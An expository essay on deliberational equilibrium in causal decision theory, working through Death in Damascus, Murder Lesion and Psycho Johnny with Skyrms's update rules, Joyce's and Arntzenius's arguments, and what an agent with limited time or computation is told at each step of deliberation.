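# Deliberating to equilibrium in causal decision theory when time and computation are limited

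## Choices that are evidence about their own consequences

Causal decision theory, which philosophers developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, ranks an agent's options by the good she expects each to bring about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, ranks them by how good a sign each would be. For most everyday choices, a causal decision theorist can work out what each option is worth and take the best. This becomes difficult when her choice is evidence about facts that are already in place and that determine how well the choice will turn out. As she makes up her mind, she learns something about those facts, which can change which option looks best. Some causal decision theorists, including Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, hold that she should decide from a state of mind that further reflection would not change. She may lack the time or computational capacity to reach that state.

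### Causal expected utility

List the ways the world might be in respects that the agent cannot influence, and call each of them a state, K. Write P(K) for her current credence in K (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) and u(A, K) for how good it would be to do act A if K holds. The causal expected utility of A is the average of those values over the states, weighted by the credences:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), summed over all the states K.

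Brian Skyrms and David Lewis each proposed a formula of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares them. For Lewis, a state is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Skyrms lets a state leave some results to chance and averages over them within each state. The two versions rank acts the same way if u(A, K) includes that average.

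The states must lie outside the agent's influence because otherwise the calculation leaves out how her choice affects which state comes about. The encyclopedia's example is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. To illustrate with invented numbers, passing is worth 10 to her, an evening's study lowers her utility by 1, and she thinks she has a 0.5 chance of passing. If her states are "I pass" and "I fail", studying scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4 and idling scores 5. Studying scores lower because it makes her worse off by 1 in each state, and the calculation ignores its effect on whether she passes. She should instead use states that describe how passing depends on studying: she passes only if she studies (credence 0.6), she passes either way (0.2), or she fails either way (0.2). Nothing she does tonight changes which of these is true. Studying now scores 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and idling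 scores 2.

So the states carry all the causal information, and the agent can have ordinary credences in them. This makes the problem possible, because her choice can be evidence about a state she cannot influence.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which adapts a story that Somerset Maugham told in a 1933 play. The story is about a thousand years older than the play. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel that night and flees to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

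Gibbard and Harper then turn the story into a decision problem by adding what the man knows. He knows that Death works from an appointment book, that Death filled it in weeks ago from very reliable predictions, and that he will die if and only if the book lists the city he goes to. He regards going to either city as strong evidence that the appointment is there.

There are two states, "the book has Aleppo" and "the book has Damascus". The book is already written, so he can't affect which state is actual. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Going to Aleppo saves him exactly when the book has Damascus, so U(Aleppo) is his credence that the book has Damascus, and U(Damascus) is his credence that it has Aleppo. The better city is therefore the one he thinks less likely to be in the book.

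Suppose the man's credence that Death's book lists Aleppo, given that he goes to Aleppo, is 0.9, and likewise for Damascus. He starts the evening inclined to stay in Damascus, with a credence of 0.30 that he will ride to Aleppo. His credence that the book lists Aleppo is then 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34. Riding has a causal expected utility of 0.66 and staying has 0.34, so he should ride.

He notices this and begins to expect that he will ride. Suppose his credence in riding rises to 0.78. By the same calculation, his credence that the book lists Aleppo is now about 0.73. Staying is worth 0.73 and riding 0.27, so he should stay. When he notices that, his credence in riding drops to 0.17. He now thinks the book probably lists Damascus, so riding is worth 0.76 and is again the better choice.

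This is decision instability, in which leaning towards either option gives the man evidence that the other is better. His values and the facts about the world stay the same throughout the evening, but his opinion of what he is about to do changes, and that changes which option looks better. Neither act is ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. If he has decided on Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9, and the same holds with the cities reversed.

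The man might toss a fair coin. If Death cannot foresee how it lands, tossing gives him an even chance whatever the book contains. On the supposition that he has decided to toss, neither city looks better than tossing, so tossing is ratifiable, unlike choosing either city. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, is wary of this solution. In a variant due to Paul Weirich, Death knows when a man randomizes and finds him wherever he is. Even in the original story, adding the coin as a third option doesn't settle what the man should do if he can only ride or stay.

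### Beliefs about one's own act

The sums above used a number that the formula for causal expected utility does not contain, the man's credence that he will ride. Call a credence of this sort, held while the agent is still deliberating, an act credence. Act credences enter by way of the credences in the states. For any state K,

P(K) = Σ P(K | A) · P(A), summed over the acts A,

where P(K | A) is the agent's credence in K given that she does A. When deliberation moves the act credences, the agent keeps each P(K | A) as it was and recomputes P(K) with the new values of P(A). This is Jeffrey conditioning, named after Richard Jeffrey, and it is the rule for someone who has become more or less confident of something without becoming certain of it. In the man's case it reduces to one line. If x is his credence that he will ride, his credence that the book has Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8x.

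Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the result as a feedback loop. The agent's credences about her acts are evidence about the states, her credences in the states determine the acts' expected utilities, and those utilities are evidence about what she will do, provided she expects to follow her decision theory.

Isaac Levi rejected the first link. He argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent who is still making up her mind has no credences about what she will do, and theories that assign her some are mistaken. Joyce replied that a deliberator may assign probabilities to any events, including her own acts. One reason for doubt is that we often measure credences by the bets a person would accept, and a bet on one's own act can change the act. Joyce's answer is to give up that method for acts but keep the credences. He also holds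 that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her acts to the evidence she had beforehand, since those beliefs partly support themselves. The dispute continues, but deliberating to an equilibrium requires act credences, so someone who sides with Levi has no reason to use it.

The assumption that P(K | A) stays fixed is easier to doubt. In the setting Huttegger studies, a deliberator learns about her own beliefs and desires as she thinks, and the better she knows them, the less evidence her eventual act can add. Her credences in K given the various acts then converge. If that happened to the man in Damascus, he would eventually stop switching between cities, because leaning towards Aleppo would no longer be evidence about which city is in the book. He would settle for whichever city he then thought less likely to be in it. Whether this would happen depends on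 what Death knows. If Death's predictions rest on facts about the man that he cannot discover by introspection, his choice will remain evidence however long he reflects, and fixed conditional credences are the right model. Armendt works with that assumption, and the example is normally understood that way.

The assumption also does not hold in every setting in which Skyrms used his model. In *Dynamic Deliberation*, Harper (1993) tested it on a two-person game in which each player updates by rerunning the other's calculations. He took two successive steps of the deliberation and calculated the fixed conditional credences that would produce them. One came out at 1.2, which is impossible. The man facing Death does not have this problem, because Death's book was finished weeks ago and does not change as he deliberates.

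### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Nothing so far explains how far the act credences should move at each step, or why they went from 0.30 to 0.78 to 0.17 in the story. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the model from Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent begins with a credence for each act and works out every act's causal expected utility on her current credences. She then shifts credence towards the acts that look good, updates her credences in the states to match, and evaluates the acts again.

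"Look good" means better than the status quo, which is the average of the acts' current causal expected utilities, weighted by the act credences:

SQ = Σ P(A) · U(A), summed over the acts A.

The status quo is what the agent can currently expect from the problem, given how likely she thinks she is to choose each option. At the start of the evening, the man's status quo is 0.30 × 0.66 + 0.70 × 0.34 = 0.436. Riding, at 0.66, is above this value, and staying, at 0.34, is below it.

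Skyrms puts two conditions on a rule for shifting the act credences. It may raise the credence of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and it must raise the total credence of all the acts that are better than the status quo, if there are any. A rule that meets both conditions "seeks the good". The conditions fix the direction of the shift but not its size, so many rules qualify, and Skyrms worked mostly with two of them.

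The Nash rule adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. For each act, take the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it does not, and call this cov(A). The new credence is

P′(A) = (k · P(A) + cov(A)) / (k + Σ cov),

where Σ cov adds up cov over all the acts and k is a positive number that measures caution. The larger k is, the more slowly the agent moves. The Darwin rule comes from evolutionary game theory and multiplies each credence by the ratio of the act's utility to the status quo: P′(A) = P(A) · U(A) / SQ. It needs a utility scale without negative values, and it has a blind spot. A credence of zero stays at zero, so a man already certain of riding would never reconsider, however good staying looked. At that extreme the rule breaks the second condition.

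Here is the man's credence that he will ride to Aleppo under each rule, starting from 0.30.

| Evaluations made | Nash rule, k = 0.1 | Nash rule, k = 1 | Darwin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The first column shows the evening described earlier. With so little caution, the man overshoots each time and swings between roughly 0.15 and 0.85 as long as he keeps thinking. With k = 1, he moves smoothly towards one half under the same rule. Wolfgang Schwarz, writing as wo (2008) in *Deliberation Dynamics*, put a simulator of the Nash rule online with Death in Damascus as a ready-made example. In the instructions, he advises anyone who fails to reach an equilibrium to increase k.

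### Equilibrium, and picking

The movement stops at x = 0.5. At that point the man's credence that the book lists Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and riding, staying and the status quo are all worth 0.5. Since neither act is better than the status quo, a rule that seeks the good raises the probability of neither. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a state of credence that further evaluation of the options does not change.

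The equilibrium does not depend on which rule the man follows. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides on Skyrms's book, states the general result. If the rule seeks the good, and if small changes in the act credences produce only small changes in the credences about states, then an equilibrium exists, and it is also an equilibrium for every other rule that seeks the good. The equilibria are the points at which no act has a higher expected utility than the status quo. Since the status quo's expected utility is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by their credences, it can match the best act only if all acts with positive credence are tied for best.

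An agent may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. The first column of the table shows this for an agent who deliberates in separate steps, so Harper's claim that a rule which seeks the good will lead to equilibrium is too strong for such an agent. Armendt is more careful. He says that in Death in Damascus, a rule that seeks the good is sure to bring credences to equilibrium without swings if they change continuously. If they change in steps, they may well swing, and guaranteeing convergence requires some further feature, such as adjustments that get smaller over time. With more than two options, it can be hard to say whether a stable equilibrium exists at all.

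At equilibrium the man still has to go to one of the two cities. He judges them equally good, so he can only pick, which means settling on one of several options he judges equally good without a reason that favours it. The figure of one half is only his credence that he will ride. Skyrms associates such a state with a "default mixed act", as if the man were carrying a coin weighted to match his credence, but Schwarz points out that one can take the model more modestly, as a claim about what the deliberator should believe, without assuming that a chance mechanism will resolve his indecision.

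Equality between the acts also does not require equal credence in them. Suppose the ride to Aleppo is unpleasant and takes 0.1 off the value of going there, whether he lives or dies. Riding is now worth 0.8 − 0.8x and staying 0.1 + 0.8x. Both are worth 0.45 at x = 0.4375. He is then somewhat more confident that he will stay, but he has no reason to prefer staying.

His credences have thus stabilized without making either act stable. If he picks Aleppo and then realizes he is going there, Damascus will look better again. The encyclopedia lists as an open question whether an unratifiable act reached in this way is rational.

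### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the most famous case of a choice that is evidence about its own consequences, deliberation doesn't change what causal decision theory recommends. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Taking both leaves her $1,000 better off in each state, so its causal expected utility is higher by exactly $1,000 whatever her credences are. As she becomes surer that she will take both, she also becomes surer that the opaque box is empty, but this never gives her a reason to leave the $1,000. Evidential decision theory favours taking the opaque box alone. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, Huttegger's figures are $900,000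 for the opaque box alone and $101,000 for both.

The agent's credences may still take a very long time to settle. If she starts at one half and utility is measured in dollars, she needs about a thousand evaluations under the Darwin rule to become 99 per cent sure that she will take both boxes. Harper complained of the same slowness in a game where later rounds of deliberation could give a player no new information, and he suggested adding a rule for stopping early in such cases. The agent facing the two boxes can stop whenever she likes, because taking both comes out better in every evaluation.

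The man in Damascus may not have time to reach equilibrium. Skyrms says a rational agent would feed the results of her deliberation back into her beliefs and evaluate again, "processing costs permitting", but this man must leave the city by dawn. If he adjusts in large steps and has time for only one evaluation, his final credences will make staying better, by 0.73 to 0.27. After a second evaluation, they would make riding better, by 0.76 to 0.24. Adjusting cautiously avoids these swings, but after three evaluations his credence that he will ride to Aleppo is still short of one half, and Aleppo is ahead by about 0.03. Should he act on whichever city is ahead when he runs out of time, or pick as though he had already reached the equilibrium?

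## What the equilibrium views require, and what they assume is free

Whether the man in Damascus may act before reaching equilibrium depends on why he should wait for it. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that an agent who acts earlier ignores evidence she could have used. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational agent should not make decisions she can foresee regretting. Both describe an agent for whom calculation takes little or no time or effort.

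### Joyce's argument from evidence

Joyce relies on two principles. Under Current Evaluation, an agent should at any moment evaluate each act by its causal expected utility, using the credences she has at that moment. Under Full Information, she should act on those evaluations only if the beliefs behind them include all the evidence that is freely available to her and relevant to what her acts would cause.

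He illustrates the difference with a blackjack player who has seen one of her two cards, a seven, but has not looked at her hole card. She knows she should stand on 17 or more and take another card on 16 or less. She puts her chance of holding at least 17 at 0.4, so her present evidence favors taking a card. The calculation is correct, but she would be foolish to act on it, because she can look at the hole card whenever she likes and loses nothing by doing so.

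Joyce applies the principles to Murder Lesion, a case that Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10 to her, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands tremble. Of people with the lesion, 80 per cent can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of people without it, only 10 per cent can, and they always hit. The agent doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Her credence that she does is 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Egan concluded that causal decision theory requires her to shoot, although two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion and miss.

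Joyce replies that she may not act on that evaluation. His argument has six steps:

1. By Current Evaluation, she should evaluate shooting at 2 and refraining at 0.
2. She can easily learn that these are her evaluations.
3. She regards herself as free to do what she thinks best. When she learns that shooting is ahead, she therefore becomes more confident that she will shoot.
4. Shooting is evidence of the lesion, so she also becomes more confident that she has it.
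5. Her evaluation of 2 therefore left out relevant evidence that was freely available, and by Full Information she should not act on it.
6. The same reasoning applies at every later stage at which either act is ahead. She may act only when the two are level, which happens when her credence in the lesion is 0.25 and both acts are worth 0.

Once she reaches equilibrium, she may shoot, refrain, or choose by tossing a coin with any bias. One might object to the fourth step that her evaluations need not be evidence about the lesion. Suppose a chance device in her brain produces the lesion at the moment of choice, one time in five, whatever she has been thinking. Then she learns nothing about her aim from finding that she favours shooting, and causal decision theory recommends that she shoot. Joyce is happy with that result, because shooting is then simply a good bet.

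### What "freely available" covers

The second step treats the agent's knowledge of her own utilities like the player's knowledge of her hole card, but the agent's knowledge takes more work to acquire. The player gets all the evidence from her card by looking once. When the agent in Murder Lesion calculates her utilities and revises her credences, the revision changes her utilities, and she has not yet calculated the new ones.

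Joyce's sample rule for revising act credences is the Darwin rule, with the utility scale shifted so that the worst outcome counts as zero. If the agent follows it and keeps her credences in the lesion given each act fixed, shooting's initial lead of 2 falls to 1.71 after one revision and 0.34 after ten. Each revision removes roughly a sixth of the remaining lead, so the lead never reaches zero. Joyce's argument has no threshold below which a lead stops being evidence, and he describes equilibrium as the limiting point of an idealized process. Strictly, then, an agent who uses this rule has not met Full Information after any finite number of revisions.

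A perfectly rational agent might not need to deliberate step by step. Her utilities follow logically from her credences and how much she values each outcome, so if she knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, she already knows her utilities. Joyce accepts this in a footnote, but replies that such an agent could never be in the starting position of Murder Lesion, where she thinks shooting is best and yet thinks she probably won't shoot. She would be in equilibrium from the outset, and only less than perfect agents have to reason their way there. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, a response to Harper, explicitly assumes that the decision maker knows all a priori truths, which sets aside any model in which calculating expected utilities gives her new information.

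This makes it hard to assume that the steps take no time. An agent needs to deliberate only if she has to work out her utilities, and working them out takes time.

Joyce's wording leaves some room for this. In a 2009 talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, he stated Full Information for all evidence "available" to the agent. By 2012 he had limited it to evidence that is "freely available". How much the principle still requires of the man in Damascus depends on what "freely" means.

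Suppose "free" means "at no cost whatever". Each evaluation takes the man some time, so Full Information never requires him to make another, and he may act on the credences he has when dawn comes. If he adjusts in large steps, those credences favour staying after one evaluation and riding after two. The principle would then let a slow thinker stay and a quicker one ride, although both began the evening with the same beliefs and values.

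Suppose instead that his utilities count as freely available because they follow from what he already believes. Then, under Full Information, he may not act on his evaluations before equilibrium, however little time he has. But he will still be either on the road or in Damascus at dawn. If he hasn't reached equilibrium by then, he can't justify his choice by its higher causal expected utility, and Full Information provides no other justification.

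Joyce's discussion of blackjack suggests a third meaning of "freely available". He calls looking at the hole card cost-free, but his reason is that the cost is negligible compared with what the player stands to win or lose on the hand. He also says she must first decide whether to gather the information at all. On this reading, evidence is freely available when it is obviously worth the cost of getting it. That seems the best interpretation, since very little evidence is strictly free, but it weakens the conclusion. The argument then shows only that an agent should deliberate to equilibrium if each further step is plainly worth taking. When steps take substantial time or computation, she has to decide whether to take another, and Full Information doesn't determine what she should decide. Armendt thinks causal decision theory can do without the extra condition on acting.

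### Arntzenius's argument from regret

Arntzenius's requirement does not mention available evidence, so it has no clause that might excuse an agent who is short of time. He begins with a maxim, named after Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions.

His main example, also adapted from Egan, is Psycho Johnny. Johnny has a button that kills all psychos. Pushing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psycho and −100 if he is, since he would then die too. Not pushing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psycho starts at 0.01, so pushing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. But that credence is 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he doesn't. Once he is sure that he will push, pushing is worth −89 (the article misprints this as −80), and he regrets the decision before he has carried it out. If he decides not to push, he becomes sure that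 he is not a psycho and regrets that decision too.

Arntzenius's solution is for Johnny to shift his credences gradually, as in Skyrms's model, until they reach equilibrium. Pushing and not pushing are equally good when his credence that he is a psycho is 1/11, since 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0. His credence that he will push must then be 10/99, because 0.9 × 10/99 = 1/11. The article prints 9/110 for the first credence and 10/110 for the second. At those values pushing is still worth 1, so Johnny would keep becoming more confident that he will push.

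On the general view, which Arntzenius calls deliberational decision theory, a rational person's credences about her acts are in equilibrium when she finishes deliberating. He favours the causal version, which also requires her rule for revising those credences to seek the good.

On the view Arntzenius tentatively adopts, having the equilibrium credences at the end of deliberation is the decision, not a preliminary to it. Johnny "decides" to push with a probability of about 0.1 simply by ending up with that much credence that he will push. Johnny could instead hand the choice to a chance device set to 0.1, but Arntzenius objects that people hardly ever have such a device and that having one would change the problem, as the coin did for the man in Damascus. His view makes decision theory evaluate credences about acts rather than acts themselves, which he calls "odd, to say the least".

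Arntzenius's theory offers little guidance to the man who must leave Damascus by dawn. If he runs out of time when his credence that he will ride is 0.48, he has fallen short of what rationality requires, whether he then rides or stays. Arntzenius gives no measure of how serious the shortfall is, so the man can't tell whether 0.48 is much better than 0.30. The theory also doesn't favour either city. Even if he had reached the required 0.5, he would still have had to pick one, and the theory's requirements don't cover that choice.

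Joyce came close to this position in his 2009 talk, with the slogan that decision theory evaluates states of mind and not actions. But he continued to hold that an agent in equilibrium can rationally perform any act that still has positive credence, and in 2012 he rejected the maxim about regret. In the equilibrium of Murder Lesion, the agent knows that she will regret whatever she does. She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she has the lesion, which would warrant regret at shooting, and a 75 per cent chance that she doesn't, which would warrant regret at refraining. Missing would be three times as bad for her as hitting would be good, so the expected loss from shooting equals the expected gain. Joyce holds that her causal expected utilities already take account of everything that matters about those regrets.

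### The model as a crutch

Arntzenius eventually suggests that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, so she would need no time or computation to deliberate. He finds it awkward to describe her as revising her credences step by step, since she would have the wrong ones at every step but the last. On this view, the step-by-step model is merely a "crutch" that helps us see that an equilibrium exists. Joyce used the same word in his talk.

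This is legitimate in a theory of ideal agents, but it means the model was not meant as advice on how to reach equilibrium, and an agent who has not yet reached it needs such advice.

In a footnote to *No Regrets*, Arntzenius concedes that there must still be facts about which rules the ideal person should use to revise her credences, even though she never uses them, because without such facts no state would count as an equilibrium. Which state counts can depend on the rule. In his talk, Joyce compared two ways of revising in a version of Murder Lesion with different numbers. If the agent keeps fixed her credence in the lesion given each act, as the man in Damascus does with Death's book, she reaches equilibrium when her credence that she will shoot is 0.60. If she instead keeps fixed her credence in each act given the lesion or its absence, she reaches it at 0.40. In both cases her credence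 in the lesion is 0.5 and the acts are equally good. Joyce leaned towards the second method but said that he had no principled argument against the first. Uncertainty about which method is right makes no difference to which acts she may choose, but it matters a great deal if, as Arntzenius holds, decision theory evaluates her credences about her acts.

### Why an equilibrium exists

To show that an equilibrium always exists, Arntzenius assumes that there are finitely many acts and states and that the rule for revising credences is continuous. Under a continuous rule, a gradual change in the credences before revision never causes a jump in the credences after it.

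We can plot Johnny's case on a square graph, with his credence in pushing before a revision along the bottom and his credence after it up the side. Since the rule is continuous, its graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where his credence is the same before and after the revision.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to larger problems. Any continuous function from a finite-dimensional, convex and compact set to itself must leave at least one point unmoved. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points, and a compact set is here one that is closed and bounded. With finitely many acts and states, the agent's possible credences form a set of this kind, so a continuous rule for revising them must leave at least one assignment of credences unchanged.

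The theorem gives her no method for finding the point, and her own revisions may keep overshooting it, as the man's did when he adjusted in large steps. The Nash rule with k = 1 made his steps small enough. Under the same rule, Johnny's credence that he will push goes from 0.01 to 0.90 and straight back to 0.01, because his utilities have a range of 110, compared with 1 for the man's. With k = 100, Johnny comes within 0.002 of equilibrium after two evaluations. To choose a suitable k, he needs to know something about the problem before he starts deliberating.

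Continuity also rules out certain predictors. Suppose Death's book lists Aleppo if the man's final credence that he will ride is 0.5 or more, and Damascus otherwise. If that credence is at least 0.5, he is certain to survive by staying, and if it is lower, he is certain to survive by riding. The two cities are never equally good, so no equilibrium exists. *No Regrets* excludes such cases in a footnote. Arntzenius allows predictors who respond to the agent's credences, but not ones whose response jumps when her credences change gradually. He thinks it very plausible that the dynamical laws of our world are continuous, and if they are, no physical system could be a predictor of the excluded kind.

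That may save the theorem, but it doesn't help the man much. A physically possible Death could come very close to the one ruled out. Suppose the chance that the book lists Aleppo rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the man's final credence goes from 0.499 to 0.501. There is an equilibrium at 0.5. But if his credence is off by 0.001 in either direction, he is certain to die in one city and certain to escape in the other.

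### The best equilibrium

Some problems have several equilibria. If the agent deliberated step by step, the equilibrium she reached could depend on her initial credences and her rule, and it might be worse than another. Arntzenius thinks this would be unfortunate for an ideally rational person. He has already given up the idea that she moves from one state to the next, and he adds the condition that she is always in an equilibrium with at least as much utility as any other.

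An invented case shows what the rider requires. A man in Damascus is dying of an illness that only one doctor can cure. Weeks ago she predicted whether he would stay or go to Aleppo, and she is now waiting in the city she predicted. Her predictions are right nine times in ten, whichever city he chooses. A cure in Aleppo is worth 1 to him, a cure in Damascus 0.8 and death 0. If he is sure that he will go to Aleppo, going is worth 0.9, and if he is sure that he will stay in Damascus, staying is worth 0.72. Both are equilibria, because in either case he has no reason to reconsider. The third equilibrium is a credence of about 0.43 that he will go to Aleppo, at which either city is worth 0.44. The rider requires him to be sure that he will go to Aleppo.

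Suppose his credence that he will go to Aleppo starts at 0.3. Aleppo is then worth 0.34 and Damascus 0.53. A rule that seeks the good has to make him less confident that he will go to Aleppo, and if he adjusts gradually, he ends up sure of Damascus. To reach the best equilibrium, he would have to become more confident of an act that he currently thinks is worse. Changing his mind also wouldn't move the doctor, and his present evidence is that the doctor is probably in Damascus. So he can't satisfy the rider by the kind of deliberation that Arntzenius's own theory prescribes. He must either have been in the best equilibrium all along or work out every equilibrium and compare them, which may itself be a hard problem. Joyce's treatment of Murder Lesion needs no such rider, because Murder Lesion has only one equilibrium.

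### The idealizations

An agent who meets the requirements of these views by deliberating would need five things that real agents lack, at least in part:

1. Her steps cost her nothing. Joyce needs this, or something close to it, to get from Full Information to equilibrium.
2. She has access to her own utilities. Time alone does not guarantee this. If she misjudges one of her credences or makes a mistake in the arithmetic, she revises her beliefs on the strength of a false figure.
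3. She can take as many steps as she likes. Even if every step were free, she might have time for only three before she had to act, and some rules approach equilibrium without ever arriving.
4. Her credences are exact. If Johnny can hold his credence in pushing only to the nearest percentage point, he has no equilibrium at all: pushing is worth 0.1 at 10 per cent and −0.89 at 11 per cent, and it is never worth exactly 0.
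5. She knows every equilibrium and what each is worth. Only Arntzenius's rider calls for this, and only in problems with more than one.

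## What a deliberator is told at each step

An agent who stops before reaching equilibrium can act only on the utilities from her latest evaluation. In Newcomb's problem it doesn't matter when she stops, because taking both boxes always has the higher utility. In other problems, which act has the highest utility can depend on her initial credences, how far she moves them at each revision and how many revisions she has made.

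### Murder Lesion, one revision at a time

Given the statistics in Egan's case, the agent aiming at the despot starts with a credence of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 that she will shoot. Her credence that she has the lesion is 2/3 given that she shoots and 0.04/0.76 = 1/19 given that she refrains.

Suppose she keeps those two conditional credences fixed, and let x be her credence that she will shoot. Then

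P(lesion) = (2/3)x + (1/19)(1 − x).

Shooting is worth 10 − 40 · P(lesion), and the equilibrium credence of 0.25 in the lesion requires x = 9/28, or about 0.321.

Joyce's rule is the Darwin rule on a scale where the worst outcome counts as zero. Here the worst outcome is shooting and missing, which has a utility of −30, so refraining counts as 30 and shooting starts at 32. The status quo is worth 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48, and the first revision raises her credence in shooting to 0.24 × 32/30.48 = 0.252. The table shows her progress from there, alongside that of an agent with the same values and conditional credences who starts with a credence of 0.5 that she will shoot. Utilities in the table are on the original scale, where refraining is worth 0, so a positive figure means shooting is ahead.

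| Revisions made | Credence in shooting, starting at 0.24 | Utility of shooting | Credence in shooting, starting at 0.5 | Utility of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 2.00 | 0.500 | −4.39 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 1.71 | 0.461 | −3.42 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 1.45 | 0.431 | −2.68 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 1.22 | 0.408 | −2.12 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.34 | 0.341 | −0.47 |
| 20 | 0.319 | 0.05 | 0.324 | −0.06 |
| Limit | 0.321 | 0 | 0.321 | 0 |

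The agent who starts at 0.24 ranks shooting above refraining at every stage, however long she deliberates, and the agent who starts at 0.5 always ranks them the reverse way. If Joyce is right that they should act only when the two acts rank equally, then neither agent should act on the ranking she has at any stage.

Near equilibrium, each revision removes about 5/28 of the remaining distance. The agent who starts at 0.24 needs 29 revisions to bring the lead from 2 to below 0.01.

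In his 2009 talk, Joyce gave a further reason for distrusting these intermediate rankings. He proposed that an agent should act on her evaluations only if they are consistent with her being highly confident that she will do what is best. Shooting ranks first only while her credence in shooting is below 9/28, so whenever she judges that shooting is best, she also thinks it at least 68 per cent likely that she will refrain. The condition is less effective against refraining, because an agent whose credence in shooting is falling from 0.5 can judge that refraining is best while being nearly 68 per cent confident that she will refrain. Whether she may then act on her judgement depends on how much confidence counts as high, for which Joyce gave no figure in his slides.

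### How fast the lead shrinks

At each revision, the Darwin rule multiplies the odds of one act against another by the ratio of their utilities. In Murder Lesion the two acts are close in value on the shifted scale, so the ratio starts at 32/30 and the first revision raises the odds of shooting by only a fifteenth. The odds change much faster in one of the games Harper used to test Skyrms's model, where a player's better act is worth 1 and the other 0.5, so the odds of the better act double each time. The player's credence in that act rises from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889 over the first three revisions, and reaches 0.996 after eight.

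The size of the shift is partly arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every utility changes their ratios without changing which act is best. Suppose the agent's table also contains an outcome worth −100, attached to a third act that she has already ruled out. If she again counts the worst outcome as zero, refraining is worth 100 and shooting 102. She then needs about a hundred revisions, instead of 29, to bring the lead below 0.01. Her deliberation is more than three times as long because of an act that has no bearing on whether she should shoot.

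Her choice of which credences to hold fixed also affects the speed. Joyce's "free" method, used in the table, fixes her credence in the lesion given each act. By the time she approaches equilibrium, she has in effect revised the statistics as they apply to her. She thinks she would shoot with probability 6/7 if she had the lesion and 1/7 if she didn't, compared with 0.8 and 0.1 in the population. His "constrained" method keeps the population figures, so her credence x that she will shoot must stay between 0.1 and 0.8, and her credence in the lesion is (x − 0.1)/0.7. The acts then have equal expected utility at x = 0.275, and the lead falls below 0.01 after 12 revisions.

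Before an agent reaches equilibrium, the two methods can disagree about which act is better. Suppose her credence that she will shoot is 0.30. On the free method, her credence in the lesion is 0.24 and shooting is better by 0.53, while on the constrained method, her credence in the lesion is 0.29 and refraining is better by 1.43. Joyce did not settle which method is right, so it remains open which act an agent should prefer if she has to stop early.

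### Larger steps

She might try to save time by taking larger steps. One way is to raise the ratio of utilities to a power before multiplying. With a power of 8, the first revision multiplies her odds of shooting by (32/30)⁸, or 1.68, where Joyce's rule multiplied them by 1.07. Her credence that she will shoot then runs as follows:

| Revisions made | Credence in shooting | Act that is ahead | Lead |
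|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | Shooting | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.346 | Refraining | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.310 | Shooting | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.326 | Refraining | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.319 | Shooting | 0.05 |

She comes as close to equilibrium in four revisions as she did in twenty under Joyce's rule. But the better act now changes with each revision, so whether shooting is better when she stops depends on whether she has made an even or odd number of revisions.

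Near equilibrium, a revision with power p removes 5p/28 of the agent's distance from the equilibrium, a fraction that follows from the rate at which the lead shrinks. At p = 5.6, she lands almost exactly on the equilibrium. Between 5.6 and 11.2, she overshoots but still lands closer than she was. Above 11.2, the equilibrium is locally unstable, meaning that if she is close to it but not on it, her next revision takes her further away. With a power of 12, her credence that she will shoot ends up swinging back and forth indefinitely between about 0.17 and 0.45.

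A power of 5 would work well for her, because it brings the lead below 0.01 in three revisions without changing which act is ahead. But to choose it, she has to know how strongly her utilities respond to her credences near the equilibrium. If she can work that out, she can probably work out the equilibrium too and skip the revisions.

With any of these powers, the rule still seeks the good in a two-act problem. Joyce adds that a rule should not abruptly cut an act's credence to zero, but that condition doesn't rule out the endless swings either.

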